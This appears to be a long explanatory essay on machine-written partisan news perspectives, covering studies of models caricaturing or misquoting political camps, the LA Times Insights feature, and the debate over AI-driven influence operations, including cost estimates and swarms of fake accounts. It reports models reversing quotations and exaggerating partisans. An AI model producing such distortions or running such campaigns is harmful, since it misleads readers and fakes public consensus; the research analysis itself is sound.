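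To check more articles, the researchers had GPT-4o select supporting quotations for 92 pairs of articles and viewpoints on the emissions pledge, and people judged whether the quotations fitted. The quotations fitted 98% of the time for the topic, but only 80% of the time for which people or countries the article viewed negatively. In one case, as evidence of doubt that China and Russia would cooperate on climate change, GPT-4o quoted a sentence reporting that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would attend the summit. In partisan writing, a mistake about whom an article criticises can reverse its meaning.

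### Two problems with the tests

Every classification test treats the political label of the article's outlet as the correct answer. If a right-leaning outlet runs an article that suits the left, a model that matches it to the left-leaning viewpoint is marked wrong, even though it may have read the article correctly. The same labels were used to sort the talking points, so a wrong label affects both the generated text and the test of it.

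If a model rates each article instead, as at the Media Bias Detector, the label depends partly on which model does the rating. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), several models scored the partisanship of individual television episodes. They ranked the episodes in mostly the same order, and all of them placed Fox News further to the right than MSNBC was to the left. But Grok 4.1 Fast gave more extreme scores than GPT-4o at both ends, and Llama 4 Scout's scores were slightly further left. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models make different kinds of mistakes when they label the ideology of news articles.

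The other problem is with the matching test, in which the pipeline scored 84.8. The researchers hid the camps' names from the viewpoints, but their published prompt labels the article's source as left-biased or right-biased. A model could therefore ignore the article and choose the viewpoint that sounds like that camp. The 11-point lead over the baseline might then show only that the finished viewpoints sound more partisan than the raw talking points.

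The published prompt is for a version of the test that also included metadata, and the prompts for other versions may have been worded differently. Still, models do respond to such labels. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), every model with enough data shifted its stance to the left when a biography identified the user as liberal. Rerunning the matching test without the label would show how much it mattered. The smaller gains on unseen articles are better evidence, because the description of that test mentions no such label.

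### How the right came to want a stricter mandate

In September 2021, Biden announced vaccination requirements for federal employees, health workers and companies with at least 100 employees. Republican governors called this an attack on individual liberty and planned to sue. In the pipeline's output, however, the right favoured "a stricter vaccination-only policy", without the option of regular testing.

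The error came from a remark by Anthony Fauci, Biden's chief medical adviser, who had told CNN that the mandate was "somewhat moderate" because it let people choose testing. Right-leaning outlets reported the remark to attack it, and one argued that Fauci's real views were even less moderate. According to GPT-3.5's summary of that article, however, the outlet complained that the mandate was too lenient while also calling Biden's actions dictatorial. Another summary presented Fauci's description of the mandate as a right-leaning view.

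GPT-3.5 wrote the right's viewpoints using these summaries and an accurate one about the governors. In one heading, it called the mandate dictatorial, and in the description below, it called the mandate both dictatorial and overly lenient. It wrote two more viewpoints in favor of stricter rules.

The human checks could have missed this. Students judging whether the viewpoints followed from the material would have compared them with the same faulty summaries. When the viewpoints were compared with the articles, the word "dictatorial" might have been enough for the whole set to pass. Readers had to know what conservatives thought about vaccine mandates to see that the text was absurd, and fewer would have noticed a similar error about a less familiar dispute.

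### From partisan to caricature

Text that is easy to recognise as left-wing or right-wing isn't necessarily faithful. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had seven models write articles from opposing positions, such as Democratic and Republican. Human annotators identified the intended slant in a sample of these articles 75% of the time, but an exaggerated article would be easier to identify. A caricature of each camp could likewise score higher than an accurate account in the pipeline's classification tests.

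The strongest evidence of exaggeration comes from models that imitate particular people. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election. The models replied to the same tweets that these people had answered. For each person, a model received either only a score for the person's political leaning, or the person's biography and 30 of their tweets without the score.

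The tweets made the imitations much more partisan. DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, produced pro-Republican replies for Republican users about 45% of the time when it had only the score and 95% when it had the tweets. For politically neutral users, its share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

A 95% match sounds like success, but real partisans don't write like that. Nudo and colleagues measured consistency by scoring each reply +1 if it supported the Republicans, −1 if it supported the Democrats and 0 if it did neither. If *C* is the user's camp on the same scale and *s* the score of a reply, then

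consistency = 1 − the average of |*C* − *s*| / 2

A Republican whose replies are half pro-Republican and half neutral scores 0.75. A model that turns every reply into a pro-Republican message scores a perfect 1, even though it is a worse imitation of that person.

The models also overused party symbols. About 4% of the real tweets contained a hashtag and 13% an emoji, while both appeared in around half of Mistral's replies. Hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 were up to 10–15 times as frequent in the models' output as in the real tweets, and DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often. A few hostile hashtags, including #oldmantrump, were slightly less common in the models' output. Roughly 5% of people's replies were toxic, and Google's models exceeded that rate when they had a user's tweets.

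Nudo and colleagues think that training teaches models to favour slogans and labels because they predict the surrounding text well. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. The study also covers short replies about an election, and hashtags are normal in such replies. Any exaggeration in an imitation newspaper column would have to take other forms, perhaps making every conservative writer angry about China.

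Models also exaggerate when they place the parties on numerical scales. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Democrats and Republicans placed themselves on scales, most running from 1 to 7, on issues such as health insurance. People and six language models also placed the two parties on the same scales.

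The researchers summarised the exaggeration with a number, γ (gamma). If *R* is the average answer of real Republicans and *D* that of real Democrats, the predicted position of Republicans is

(1 + γ)*R* − γ*D* = *R* + γ(*R* − *D*)

A γ of 0 means the prediction is accurate, and a positive γ means it places Republicans further from Democrats than they really are. Suppose the real averages are 4.5 for Republicans and 3.5 for Democrats. People in the survey had a γ of 0.44, so they would place Republicans at about 4.9. GPT-4, with a γ of 0.89, would place them at about 5.4, and GPT-3.5, the model in the pipeline, with a γ of 1.66, would place them at about 6.2. All six models exaggerated more than people did, though the results varied widely from question to question.

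Part of this gap may not be an error. The survey asked people about themselves and the models about "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party", and a party's platform can be more extreme than its average supporter. But this difference can't explain why the models exaggerated more than people who answered the same question.

Simple instructions made some models exaggerate less. When Jeoung and colleagues warned GPT-4 about stereotyping, asked for its reasons or had it revise its answer, its score on another measure of exaggeration fell from 115 to between 25 and 33. The real survey answers scored 18. But the warning made the small Llama 3 model slightly worse.

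Stereotypes persist in newer models. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared real people with GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini, which answered as partisans who had read briefing material. On questions about the opposing party, GPT-5.1's answers moved in the opposite direction from people's. Gemini's answers were close to people's on those questions but moved the wrong way on questions about the persona's own party. The study attributes both failures to stored stereotypes that override the briefing. The pipeline carries the same risk.

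Personas also affect how models judge propaganda. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small open-weight models to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine and excerpts from news articles. Half of the texts used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. The table gives the average ratings that their statistical model estimated.

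| Persona | Tweets without these techniques | Tweets with them | News without these techniques | News with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Typical" user | 2.92 | 2.10 | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| Left-leaning | 3.36 | 2.41 | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Right-leaning | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.39 | 3.55 |

The models marked the manipulative tweets down by almost a point when responding as typical or left-leaning users, but not at all when responding as right-leaning users. The differences were much smaller for news.

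Antelmi and colleagues didn't ask real conservatives to rate the same texts, so we can't tell whether this is another caricature of the right. The manipulative texts might also have contained more right-wing opinions than the others, in which case the persona could have been endorsing those opinions rather than the manipulative technique. The experiment does show that a single word in the prompt can remove most of a model's tendency not to endorse manipulative language.

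### Quotations that change sides

A partisan article can also be unfaithful to the people it quotes. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) had seven models write 10,850 news articles on 31 political topics. For each article, a model received ten short interview statements from invented people. The mix ranged from one left-wing and nine right-wing statements to the reverse, with as many left-wing as right-wing statements overall.

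About 51% of the articles leaned left, 43% leaned right and 6% were neutral. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had the most lopsided split, with 62% of its articles leaning left and 35% right. GPT-4o's split was nearly even, at 49% left and 47% right, although it had chosen the left-wing statement 98% of the time when it had to pick between two. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (Trhlik and Stenetorp, 2024), an earlier study of 56,700 generated articles, also found a consistent political slant in models trained to follow instructions.

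The quotations are more troubling because 33% to 38% of them, depending on the model, showed the speaker supporting the side they had opposed. In one article, Hannah, who had given a right-wing opinion, appeared as a supporter of left-wing policies. The prompt had required exact quotations and prohibited presenting altered text as a direct quotation.

However, the prompt also encouraged bias by describing the model as a reporter who doesn't aim for neutral coverage and allowing it to omit, combine or rewrite statements to suit its own position. Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt didn't create the bias, because the models produced different mixes of left, neutral and right articles. But models can respond differently to the same prompt, and a prompt that asks for slanted articles will naturally produce few neutral ones.

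The scoring made neutral articles even rarer, because an article counted as neutral only if its points added up to exactly zero. GPT-4o scored the headline, the conclusion and each quotation, giving negative points for left-wing content and positive points for right-wing content. A reversed quotation counted three times as much as an accurate one. GPT-4o's ratings agreed almost perfectly with those of two human raters, but the check covered only 150 articles, all on immigration and from one model.

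The reversal rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model writes an ordinary news report. It is more relevant to partisan perspectives, since people who want one will often give much the same instructions. The pipeline avoids some of this risk because its viewpoints summarise outlets' positions and seldom need to quote anyone. But it made a similar mistake about Fauci, attributing one side's words to the other.

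### Which camp the models get wrong

The models represented the right somewhat less faithfully than the left in the studies of imitation and quotation. Nudo and colleagues found that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. Yoo and Shin found that the models reversed about 38% of the quotations from right-wing speakers and 31% of those from left-wing speakers. Two-thirds of DeepSeek-R1's reversals turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one, while GPT-4o's were split almost evenly between the two directions.

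By contrast, Jeoung and colleagues found that all six models shifted Democrats' answers on the election survey further from the real ones than they shifted Republicans' answers, though the results again varied widely between questions. A general left-wing slant would not produce that pattern. Models may write more fluently for the left yet give a cruder picture of ordinary Democrats, who are often more moderate than the activists and columnists in the training data.

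Outside the United States, the errors don't divide simply between left and right. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes earlier work in which models translated European Parliament speeches from the traditional left and right better than those from the radical left and far right, and also did badly with the Greens. This is plausibly because the models were trained on less text from these parties, or less text that resembles their speeches.

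Faithfulness also depends on the size of the model. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses, includes a test of whether models can reproduce 4,788 official positions of 64 German parties. Among European models, the median accuracy was 31% for small ones and about 59% for medium-sized and large ones. Partisan perspectives from a model small enough to run on a home computer may therefore be unfaithful, at least when the model has no articles to work from.

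Real votes provide a stricter test than another model's opinion. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models played individual members and predicted their votes with an F1 score of 0.80. The simulated members also broke with their political groups about as often as the real ones did, and a member's national party was the most useful information for prediction. Predicting a yes or no is easier than giving the reasons for it, though. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) reports a similar limit, that language models can put parties in order on an issue but not identify where each one stands.

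## The case for partisan perspectives as an aid to understanding

People often misunderstand what their political opponents believe, and supporters of machine-written partisan perspectives hope to correct this. In the American election survey described in the previous section, for example, respondents exaggerated the distance between the two parties. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) cites research linking such misunderstandings to polarisation and instability.

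A Democrat might assume that conservatives opposed Biden's emissions pledge because they don't care about the climate. She would learn from a good right-leaning perspective that many objected to American households paying while China kept building coal plants. She may still think they are wrong, but she would be disagreeing with the reasons they gave. Comparing left- and right-leaning perspectives can also show where they agree, such as in their complaint that the CDC's mask guidance was ambiguous. Nakshatri and colleagues built their pipeline to find both agreements and disagreements.

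Human editors already prepare accounts of the news from both sides, but slowly. The Flip Side covered nearly 1,000 issues in about six years, while the pipeline's event search found 611 events in 2021 alone, on just 11 subjects. A language model could prepare both accounts for all of those events.

A single summary meant to be neutral would be simpler than partisan versions, but it may still be slanted. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (2024) compared four models' default summaries of polarising articles with versions written for Democrats and Republicans, and found that the defaults were not neutral. Readers can allow for a slant if it is labelled, but are less likely to notice it if it isn't. Later evidence weakens this argument somewhat. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that summaries from AI tools built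 into web browsers were 82.8% accurate on average and less politically biased than the articles they summarised. Still, a second account can supply what an article's author left out, which a summary of that article can't do.

### Sorting a mixed pile of opinions

Deas and McKeown tested whether models can tell left from right without the outlet labels the pipeline relies on. Their dataset, PoliSum, covers 907 issues from The Flip Side's archive, each with a headline, about ten passages of published commentary and a short summary of each side's view. On California's gig-work law, for instance, the left's summary is that Uber should have to treat its drivers as employees, and the right's is that it should not have to.

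A model receives unlabelled passages that alternate between left and right, and must write one sentence for each side. It has to work out both what each passage says and which side it comes from. The 11 models ranged from BART and T5, which are older than ChatGPT, to GPT-4o.

Deas and McKeown used automatic measures to check how closely each sentence matched The Flip Side's own summary and whether the relevant passages supported the sentence. Six political science students also rated a sample of 40 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning summaries on five qualities, with higher scores being better.

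| Quality | What the students judged | The Flip Side | Mistral | Mixtral | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | Is the side for or against? | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Object | For or against what? | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Intensity | How strongly does it feel? | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Consensus | How far do its writers agree? | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Reasoning | Do the passages support the explanation? | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

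GPT-4o did better than the published summaries on every quality, but the comparison is a little unfair because its sentences were about twice as long. A summary such as "The right applauds Barrett's confirmation", about the Supreme Court justice Amy Coney Barrett, is too short to give reasons.

Deas and McKeown nevertheless conclude that all the models struggled to stay faithful to the intended perspective. On AlignScore, an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 41 for the left and 52 for the right, while sentences copied straight from the passages scored about 97. But a copied sentence is bound to agree with its source, so 97 is a very hard standard for a paraphrase. AlignScore also gave one pair of summaries about Attorney General William Barr 0.8 for the left and 94.4 for the right, although Deas and McKeown saw no noticeable error in either. They suspect that the measures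 themselves are politically biased.

The way the models used the passages is better evidence of a problem. T5, its successor Flan-T5 and Mistral drew about equally on both sides' passages whichever side they were summarising. The stronger models mostly drew on the correct side, but every model took more from the first passage than from later ones. They also tended to take points from a few writers instead of combining points from all of them. A summary of the left's views could therefore depend on which writer's passage came first.

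### From a Reddit thread to a balanced article

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) combines competing views into a single article. A user picks a Reddit discussion, and a model identifies its main topics. For each topic, GPT-4o produces several opinions that agree and several that disagree, each with a reason and the value behind it. The system summarises the two sets separately, merges the summaries and has GPT-4o expand the result into a news article. A classifier then highlights sentences that look biased, and other models offer neutral replacements, which the user can accept or ignore.

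Keeping the two sides apart until late in the process lets a user compare the article with the separate summaries and see what was left out. However, the evaluation doesn't show that the articles are fair. Ghosh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's opinions differed more from one another than those of models in an earlier study, but a model could do well on that test by inventing six very different opinions that nobody in the thread holds.

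The rewriting cut the estimated probability of bias by up to 91.5%, according to the same detector that the system uses to find biased sentences. The published examples show mild edits, such as replacing "serves as a poignant example of" with "illustrates" and deleting "careful" before "blend of diplomacy". Edits like these would have changed little in the two newspaper reports on Biden's pledge, which differed greatly in the facts they left out.

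The prompt asks for a "long, engaging news article" based on a short summary and some keywords, so the model has to add material of its own, which raises the question of where the facts come from. Ghosh and colleagues warn against using the system for high-stakes editorial work without human oversight. They did not test the articles on readers.

### The *Los Angeles Times* adds a button

Patrick Soon-Shiong, the medical entrepreneur who owns the *Los Angeles Times*, made the best-known attempt to bring the idea to the public. In October 2024 he stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and three of its six editorial writers resigned. He then described a tool that would let readers "press a button and get both sides" of a story, as Poynter quoted him. He also had a commercial reason, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *Patrick Soon-Shiong’s controversial shakeup at the L.A.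 Times* (2024) that a newspaper could survive only by not being "an echo chamber of one side".

The feature, Insights, appeared on 3 March 2025. In *A letter to readers*, Soon-Shiong (2025) said it would give readers "a wide range of different AI-enabled perspectives" on some opinion pieces. Clicking the button brought up a political rating (such as "center-left"), a summary of the column, and opposing views with references. The paper's editorial staff did not write or check them.

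Insights went wrong within a day, on a column by Gustavo Arellano. He had argued that Anaheim, California, should not forget a Ku Klux Klan rally held there a century earlier that drew over 20,000 people. Insights generated a response stating that local histories sometimes presented the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change, rather than as "an explicitly hate-driven movement", and that critics thought the subject distracted from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city.

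The LA Times removed the notes. Soon-Shiong, its owner, had seen neither the column nor the response when the CNN reporter Reilly interviewed him hours later (*The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK*). He said the removal showed that the system had "checks and balances", but also that his team found it hard to check every response in real time.

The sentence about the Klan was more defensible than the headlines suggested. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* quotes the ending that many news reports dropped, "minimizing its ideological threat". The full sentence describes how local people played down the Klan, and Arellano himself said that the AI "actually got that right". Hector Becerra, the managing editor, blamed the roundabout wording for the misunderstanding. The placement probably contributed too, because a description of people making excuses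 for the Klan looks like another excuse when it appears under a column condemning the Klan, in a space for opposing views.

Other failures were less dramatic. *The end of the op-ed* (Walfisz, 2025) describes a column urging Democrats to learn to talk to working-class voters. Insights generated the objection that conceding on gay and transgender rights would demoralise the party's base, although the columnist had written about changing tactics without giving up those rights. Reilly reports that Insights gave a centrist label to a column by the Republican commentator Scott Jennings on Donald Trump's response to the Los Angeles wildfires. The counterpoint omitted Trump's threat to withhold federal aid. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, reviewed the tool and found weak sources, duplicated references and citations to pages that did not contain the cited point.

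Matt Lewis, a self-described Reagan Republican, told the Associated Press that Insights' counterpoints to his columns were "very fair", according to Dayton Daily News' *Don't like a columnist's opinion?*. He was less impressed by the ratings, because Insights had called him "center-left" for criticising Trump. AllSides supported the paper's aim but rated more than a third of 33 sampled articles as further left than Insights had. AllSides is not a neutral judge, since it sells its own ratings and had worked with the paper before the launch.

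Benton (2025) argued in *There’s another reason the L.A. Times’ AI-generated opinion ratings are bad* that the ratings make columns less persuasive by "increasing the cost of changing your mind". A conservative who is halfway to agreeing with a column learns from a "center-left" label that he is about to side with the other team, which would defeat the purpose of showing him the column.

The paper kept Insights on other opinion pieces, and its page for the feature was still online in July 2026. It never launched the separate "bias meter" Soon-Shiong had wanted, to Becerra's relief.

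### Similar products, and the missing readers

Other companies apply the idea to news reports. Particle, a news app, combines coverage from many outlets into short summaries. According to WAN-IFRA's *Particle a new player in the AI news game* (2024), the app's "Opposite Sides" feature includes a chart of how liberal and conservative sites are reporting a story. Ground News lets readers compare partisan coverage, and its average score in Apple's app store is 4.7 out of 5 from about 43,000 ratings.

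That rating shows that many people who chose such an app enjoy it, but it doesn't measure whether they understand their opponents any better. People who download an app to compare coverage may also be unusually open-minded already. The *Los Angeles Times* might have better data, because Insights reached people who had come for a column and not for balance. The Associated Press asked how readers were responding and got no reply. Separate experiments have tested whether reading the other side reduces hostility, but few of them involve products like these.

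### Objections and replies

Journalists use "false balance" for coverage that gives two positions equal standing when the evidence strongly favours one. AutoJourn's instructions create this risk by requiring the merged summary to represent both sides equally. If 95 people in a thread accept that humans are warming the climate and five deny it, the view of those five would get half the space in the summary.

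Defenders can reply that describing a belief is different from vouching for it. Anyone trying to understand conservatives needs to know if many of them doubt a scientific finding, whether or not the doubts are justified. This reply is strongest when the text reports what a camp's outlets have published. Another advantage of the pipeline is that it can leave a side blank, as it did for the left on the minimum wage. Insights, by contrast, existed to supply opposing views, but some columns, including one against the Klan, have no respectable opposite.

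But how often a claim recurs doesn't show whether it is true. If a false claim appears in 40 articles, it will become a prominent talking point, and the pipeline will write it up fluently. A publisher would have to put a fact-check next to it, which would require much of the human work that the pipeline was supposed to save.

The division into two camps is harder to defend on principle. Deas and McKeown accept that left and right don't cover the range of political views and say they chose them because the data came that way. A conservative who dislikes a Republican president can end up rated "center-left", as Lewis was. More camps are technically possible, though. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) describes models trained to give the views of all the Swiss parties, using data from Smartvote, a service that collects candidates' answers to a political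 questionnaire. The trained models gave more accurate and more varied answers than untrained ones, and human judges preferred them. A developer who wanted to add American libertarians or the religious left would first need a comparable set of labelled texts.

The most serious worry is that anyone who can produce both accounts could choose to publish just one. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people who saw a one-sided AI summary above or among their search results moved towards its position, compared with people who saw no summary. Nakshatri and colleagues acknowledge that their system could be misused, for example to target people for their beliefs, but they released their data and their small model. Deas and McKeown were more careful. They shared their dataset only with researchers who have The Flip Side's permission, and they avoided fine-tuning.

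Supporters can fairly say that a propagandist has little need for a pipeline that reads dozens of articles and writes up both sides, because a one-line persona prompt will produce a slanted column. They can also design products that always show the two accounts together. That protects readers only while the text stays where the publisher put it. Other outlets dropped the last four words of the sentence about the Klan as soon as they began to quote it.

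## The dispute over how dangerous cheap partisan text is

Both sides accept that anyone can now get a slanted column from a one-line persona prompt, but they disagree about how dangerous this is. Some researchers think the work of writing used to limit propaganda and that language models have removed this limit. Sceptics think writing was never the limit, so making it easier changes little.

### Writing as a limit on propaganda

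An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shape opinion in a target public. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, worked out how language models might change such operations, drawing on a workshop with 30 specialists. With the parts that later researchers added, the case for serious danger runs like this:

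1. An operation needs a steady supply of text that suits its audience.
2. The cost of paying people to write that text limits who can run an operation and how large it can grow.
3. Language models write usable text for a tiny fraction of the cost.
4. More groups will therefore run operations, which will be larger and harder to detect.
5. The extra text will damage democratic politics, either by changing opinions or by giving a false picture of what the public thinks.

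The best evidence that writing limited propaganda operations comes from those that took shortcuts. The Inside Syria Media Center, a news website run by Russian military intelligence, published articles under the names of invented journalists. Articles under one name began to copy articles under another, and an editor who had received a submission from one of the invented journalists noticed and started to investigate. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts and websites, later hired real freelancers who didn't know whom they were working for. Some of them looked into their employers, and that operation was exposed too. On social media, operators posted the same message from many accounts, which made the accounts easy to find.

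A language model would have made all three shortcuts unnecessary, since it writes a long article in seconds and words it differently each time. Goldstein and colleagues also mention that a model could summarise other people's articles with an ideological slant. Such a summary is very close to a partisan perspective.

Cheap machine-written text also lets people who could never have hired a staff of writers run influence campaigns. In October 2019 the state of Idaho asked for public comments on a change to Medicaid, its health programme for people on low incomes. A medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, a model far weaker than the original ChatGPT, as if they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers who later read both the GPT-2 comments and human-written ones could not tell them apart.

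### What the text costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used press reports about Russian operations to estimate the cost of writing propaganda by hand. The workers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour, so a post cost between 6 cents and $1.91. The average across the combinations he simulated was 44 cents.

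For a current comparison, Puter's *DeepSeek API Pricing* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.30 per million tokens of input and $1.20 per million tokens of output at peak times. A token is a word or a piece of one. Musser puts a social media post at about 40 tokens. If the prompt takes another 200, one post costs

200 × $0.30/1,000,000 + 40 × $1.20/1,000,000 ≈ $0.00011

or about a hundredth of a cent. That is roughly 4,000 times cheaper than the human average. A model that writes out its reasoning first would use more tokens, but ten times the bill would still be only a tenth of a cent.

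Longer texts are cheap too. Having the model read three news articles, about 4,500 tokens in all, and write a partisan version of 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words, costs about 0.28 cents. At that rate, a left-leaning and a right-leaning account of each of the 611 news events that Nakshatri and colleagues found in 2021 would cost about $3.40 in total.

Careful operators would want someone to check the output, and checking costs far more than the model. Let *h* be the cost of a human-written post, *a* the number of posts a person can review in the time it takes to write one, *c* the model's cost per post, and *p* the share of its posts that are usable. Each usable post then costs

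(*h*/*a* + *c*) / *p*

The table uses Musser's 44 cents for *h*, and assumes that a person reviews text five times as fast as they write it and accepts half of what the model produces.

| | One post | 10,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | $0.44 | $4,400 |
| A model writes it and a person reviews it | $0.18 | about $1,760 |
| A model writes it and nobody reviews it | $0.0001 | about $1 |

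With these reviewers, the model saves money as long as more than one post in five is usable. Musser tried a range of reviewing speeds and found a break-even point of around one usable post in four, and that a highly reliable model could cut the cost of content by up to 70%.

Lower model prices therefore matter less than better models, which let the operator accept more of the output or stop reviewing it. In 2023, Musser put the cost of a post from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, at about a quarter of a cent. Price cuts since then have lowered the cost of a reviewed post by less than half a cent. Operators who only want to drown out a subject may not care about quality and could have skipped the review years ago.

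Musser counted only the cost of content. He warns that for some operations, maintaining the fake accounts and finding the right channels may cost more than the writing, and sceptics base much of their argument on that possibility.

### A propaganda factory on a home computer

An operator who sends prompts to a company's model risks discovery because the company can read them. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether smaller models running on ordinary hardware could be used instead. He used three open-weight models with between 24 and 30 billion parameters, and Gemini Nano, a small model built into Google's Chrome browser.

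Each model played eight personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right commenter, in 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The model replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. This produced 11,520 replies, and the models never refused.

The replies typically scored just above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 for matching the persona's style, tone and political stance. The choice of persona affected the result more than the choice of model, so an operator who lost access to one model could switch to another. The far-left and far-right personas also became more extreme when they answered a counter-argument. Depending on the model, 42–64% of their first replies combined strong language with clear ideological markers, compared with 69–85% of their replies to a counter-argument.

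These scores came from one of the four models that wrote the replies, and no human checked the scores. The models also followed some simple instructions badly. No model kept more than a quarter of its replies to the original posts within 20% of the requested length.

Olejnik concludes that extreme voices are easier to automate than moderate ones. Part of that result comes from his scoring, though. His measure of ideological adherence gives 30% of its weight to intensity, so a model that imitates a moderate well loses points for sounding moderate.

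As a defence, he also proposes looking for accounts whose opinions and manner stay suspiciously constant across discussions. This may work, but he didn't measure how consistent real commenters are, and some committed partisans are very consistent. He didn't test whether the replies would persuade anyone.

### From many texts to a false public

Identical copies of a column posted under the names of 500 invented Ohio parents are easy to spot. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how a more advanced operation could avoid being spotted this way. The 22 people who wrote it include the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister during its 2024 election.

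They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal in different words. The accounts adapt to the responses they get, need little human supervision and operate on several platforms. Each invented Ohio parent would then have a posting history and a hometown, answer questions, and drop any argument that failed. The operator could test many versions of a message and spread the successful ones within minutes.

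The main danger they see is a fake consensus, which can mislead readers even if no individual post is false or especially persuasive. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, but a crowd's judgement is informative only if its members reach their views independently. If 500 parents complain about the cost of Biden's emissions pledge, a reader may reasonably think the complaint has merit, but if one operator controls all 500 accounts, their posts carry no more information than a single complaint.

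Schroeder and colleagues admit that the best-known earlier operation, the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, achieved little by this measure. One percent of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, and add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But faster writing alone would not widen such a campaign's reach, and a swarm would have to get its posts in front of many more people.

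They call their claims about harm conditional, since much depends on how platforms rank posts and whether the platforms profit from fake activity. Olejnik, who shares their concern, describes the paper as a conceptual model without measurements. He has since joined Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues in applying the argument to Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026).

### Attention is scarcer than text

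In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that a shortage of text never protected anyone, because the internet already holds far more misleading material than people read. Making more requires only a picture taken out of context or a plainly false statement. A new article has no effect until someone sees it, and during an election it competes for attention with thousands of other messages, as well as with sport and entertainment.

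They also argue that demand matters more than supply. People who distrust vaccines are much more likely to visit websites that confirm their doubts, and a small minority of highly motivated people accounts for most of the exposure to false and inflammatory content. These people already have plenty of such content to read. Most others get their news from a few sources they trust, and a model can't easily make an unknown website as trusted as the BBC.

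Even messages that reach people usually change little. Candidates, parties and their supporters spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections. Yet Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choices in general elections at zero. In another experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

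Laboratory studies often find larger effects, partly because researchers pay participants to read a message or talk to a chatbot. Outside the laboratory, people can scroll past. They also consider the source. Psychologists have found that repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it, but not if they distrust the person making it. Repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely to.

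Much of this evidence concerns false claims and paid advertisements. A partisan perspective, by contrast, can consist entirely of true statements and may appear in an outlet its readers trust. Simon and Altay argue that a trusted outlet would ruin itself by publishing AI fabrications, but this doesn't apply to an outlet that uses a model to slant accurate news. Their argument about scarcity still applies, since politicians and partisan outlets have always been able to select true facts that suit them.

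The evidence that models can persuade had grown by September 2026, and Simon (2026) accepted it in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He calls persuasion the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the hard part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs $48–75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

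This estimate supports the sceptics. A machine-written post costs thousands of times less than a human-written one, but persuading a voter costs only 25–52% less, because the campaign still has to pay for the voter's attention. Many campaign managers would still welcome halving their costs. The estimate also describes campaigns that pay for access to voters, and a network of fake accounts might reach them for less.

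### What propagandists want from AI

Both arguments rest partly on guesses about what propagandists would do with a language model. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) instead draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, conducted around those countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan the researchers spoke to "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to political consultants, influencers and others who make the content.

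The defenders saw relatively few deepfakes (realistic fakes that show a candidate doing or saying something damaging), though they had expected many. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, and often made their use of AI obvious. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said of one flattering image of a candidate, "We purposefully made it more cartoony". People who liked the message did not care whether the picture was real.

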